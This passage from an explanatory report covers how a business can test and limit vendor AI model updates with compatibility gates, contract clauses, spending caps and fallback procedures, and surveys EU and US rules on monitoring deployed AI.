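Pinning a model version lets a company decide when to move to a new one. The monitoring that found no suspected changes at OpenAI gives this measure some support. But the company still needs a way to decide whether to accept the next version.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose compatibility gates in *Test Before You Deploy*. The customer first writes measurable rules for the model, which the paper calls production contracts, although the provider does not sign them. The customer then sorts its test cases into categories by what could go wrong, runs each case several times, and records the results with the model version and date. A gate compares the results in each category with that category's minimum. If any category falls short, someone has to review the update before the customer adopts it. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, more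 than 95% of database programs must pass their tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no program may violate the security rules.

Suppose the distributor uses a general model with a pinned version and has 400 old purchasing decisions on which its experienced buyers agree. It runs them through the pinned version and its proposed replacement:

| Category | Cases | Minimum | Pinned version | New version |
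|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic suppliers | 300 | 93% | 282 right (94%) | 291 right (97%) |
| Overseas suppliers | 60 | 85% | 54 right (90%) | 46 right (77%) |
| Suppliers with conflicting records | 40 | 80% | 34 right (85%) | 35 right (88%) |
| All cases | 400 | none | 370 right (92.5%) | 372 right (93%) |

The new version is slightly better overall, but the gate blocks it because its score fell on the overseas suppliers. Suppose that, of those 60 cases, ten are right only with the old version and two only with the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the decline is probably real. A buyer reads the ten cases and finds that the new version treats every long lead time as a delay. The distributor adds a sentence to its prompt defining a late delivery as one that misses the agreed date. It then reruns all 400 cases, because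 the new sentence could have lowered the domestic scores. Orders continue to go through the pinned version until every category passes.

The minimums are hard to set. If each of three categories has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the gate will block about 14% of harmless updates. Even when a rule allows no failures, passing can depend on luck. A model that breaks the required format once in 500 replies would pass a test of 400 replies 45% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many repetitions are enough.

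In a small trial, they tested seven Claude models through the chat website, running 25 programming prompts by hand three to five times each. Database and login functions stayed stable across the models, but structured output did not. One model wrapped its output in extra information, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Faults like these could stop a customer's software even if the new model is more capable.

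Chishti and colleagues also report that a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent update, but identical prompts sometimes gave different results in their other runs, so chance could explain it. The trial supports testing by category. It did not involve a working company or measure whether a gate prevented losses, so the full procedure remains a recommendation.

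A gate can hold back an update only if the old version is still available. If the provider changes the model behind the same name, the customer finds out afterwards and can only change its prompt, switch to another model or stop using the system. A pinned version also expires, whether or not a replacement has passed the gate, so the customer needs to start testing replacements soon after the provider announces the retirement.

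Pinning cannot help when other parts of the system change, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Chishti and colleagues cite an earlier fault at Anthropic that inserted stray foreign characters into some answers without any change to the programming interface. Pinning also has no effect on the distributor's own document store, and it keeps an outdated judgement about large stocks in place. The distributor should therefore rerun its test set every month or so, even when nobody has announced an update, and replace old cases when the market changes.

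### What a contract can secure

Many of these measures require the provider's cooperation. The table compares five useful contract clauses with what providers already offer in their published terms and documentation:

| Clause | What the customer would gain | What providers publish or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Time to test a replacement | OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model; changelogs cover changes to existing models less well |
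| Test access | Permission to compare versions | Three of nine model makers leave benchmarking unrestricted; Cohere prohibits it |
| Rollback | A way back after a bad update | Five of the nine document pinned versions; the host Replicate keeps old versions available |
| Separation of data | Protection from other customers' bad records | OpenAI and Microsoft reserve fine-tuned models for the customer; Salesforce and Atlassian pool some customer data, with different rights to opt out |
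| Incident reports | A list of past decisions to recheck | Anthropic has published accounts of some faults after fixing them |

Nobody seems to have tested whether customers with these clauses suffer smaller losses, but past cases suggest how to word them. A notice clause limited to new models would not have covered any of the three Claude Code problems, so it should also cover changes to standing instructions, filters and reasoning settings. An incident report should give the dates and affected products so that the distributor can find the orders it placed in that period. Unity's loss is a reason to keep customers' data separate, or at least to limit how much one customer's records can influence a shared model.

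A contract clause gives the customer little protection if the provider pays almost nothing for breaking it. Anthropic usually caps its liability at twelve months' fees, so a distributor that pays $6,000 a year and loses $50,000 because of a faulty score could recover at most $6,000.

Small customers may also have to accept the standard terms, and even banks have trouble negotiating. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), bank trade groups ask US regulators to take account of banks' limited bargaining power with vendors and to clarify that banks need not directly manage their vendors' own suppliers. This may fairly reflect what banks can do, but it would leave a gap in oversight if a software vendor rents its model from one company and its computers from another. A customer that cannot negotiate can still choose a provider with better standard terms and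 keep its documents and test cases in a form that another provider's model can use.

### Limiting what a score can do

Some measures limit the damage from a wrong score, whatever caused the error. The simplest is to restrict what a score can trigger. A cap on how many unsold houses Zillow could hold would have reduced its loss whether the forecasts or the managers were to blame. This measure therefore has support from a real case, though not from a controlled test.

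The distributor could let the assistant place orders of up to $500 and send larger ones to a buyer. If 30 of the morning's 40 drafts fall within that limit, faulty scores can misdirect at most $15,000 in unreviewed orders that morning. With ten drafts to review in three hours instead of 40, the buyer would have 18 minutes for each rather than four and a half, enough to open some delivery records or phone a supplier. The experiment with pathologists gives some support for allowing more time, since time pressure made their AI-induced errors larger, but it did not test whether a longer review of purchase orders catches more mistakes.

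The limit should depend more on the consequences of an error than on how advanced the model is. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, says in a framework for its examiners that a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

A spending limit does not stop a small bias from affecting hundreds of small orders. The distributor could also ensure that no supplier loses all its orders because of a score alone. Alder would then continue to generate delivery records, which may eventually show that its score is too low.

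For large orders, a buyer could write down an estimate before seeing the assistant's. The experiment with pathologists only partly supports this, because some of them still gave up a right answer for the AI system's wrong one. The order should therefore go to a second buyer if the two estimates differ by more than, say, eight points. In Alder's case, the first buyer's 83 and the assistant's 71 would trigger this check.

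The second estimate also has to use different evidence. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of false complaints. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. If both rely on the same forged letter, they will tend to fail together, and both could miss as many as 30%. Asking a second company's model to score Alder from the same document store would protect against a bad model update but do little against the letter. Calling the customer who supposedly complained would be a better check.

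Finally, a company needs a way to work without the model. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts during the first Covid wave because nurses and doctors could still assess patients themselves. The distributor would need to keep a current supplier list, recent delivery figures and a simple scoring sheet outside the assistant, and have buyers use them for a day every few months. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists similar arrangements for banks, which may document and test how they would suspend a system, continue their work and recover. The Michigan case shows that a pause is possible, but regular practice is only a recommendation.

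### What official rules require

The main rules and guidance differ in whom they address and whether anyone has to follow them:

| Rule or guidance | Customer | Provider | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Must oversee and monitor use | Must build in accuracy and protection against attacks | Binding, but these duties do not apply yet |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Banks should validate and monitor vendor models | No direct duties | Not enforceable |
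| OCC framework for examiners | Banks may face questions about AI controls | No direct duties | Creates no new requirements |
| NIST reports on poisoning and monitoring | No duties | No duties | Voluntary |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals most directly with poisoning. Under the text adopted in 2024, a provider must design a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased output will influence later input. This is the feedback problem that lenders have. According to IBM, high-risk systems also require monitoring after release and controls on data quality.

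The customer, which the Act calls the "deployer", has separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties, so a company planning to fine-tune one should first check whether this would apply.

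An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for employment and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. A bank's system for assessing consumers' credit could fall under the rules. The distributor's supplier scores probably do not, because choosing a valve supplier is not a listed high-risk use.

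In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, a bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps some details secret. It should then keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. If it customises the model, it should document and justify the changes. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

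The guidance covers traditional statistical models and some AI, such as a vendor's credit-scoring formula, but excludes generative AI and agents. A bank could therefore find detailed advice there on the formula but none on a language model that summarises the same loan files. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of these newer systems.

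The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with its framework for examiners, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework calls them "super intelligence", the term the US government now uses for AI in general. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may reassess a system after a material change and adapt its checks if a third party keeps updating the model. Banks do not have to do either, but examiners can ask about such controls, and a bank that has no answer may feel pressure to introduce them. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own questions and risk levels, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

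These rules and frameworks rely heavily on monitoring, but there are few agreed methods for it, so a bank that follows the advice to monitor its vendor's model may have to devise its own tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers for NIST and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One participant said it was often "unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Participants also described a lack of trusted standards, poor visibility into models and confusion about where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.
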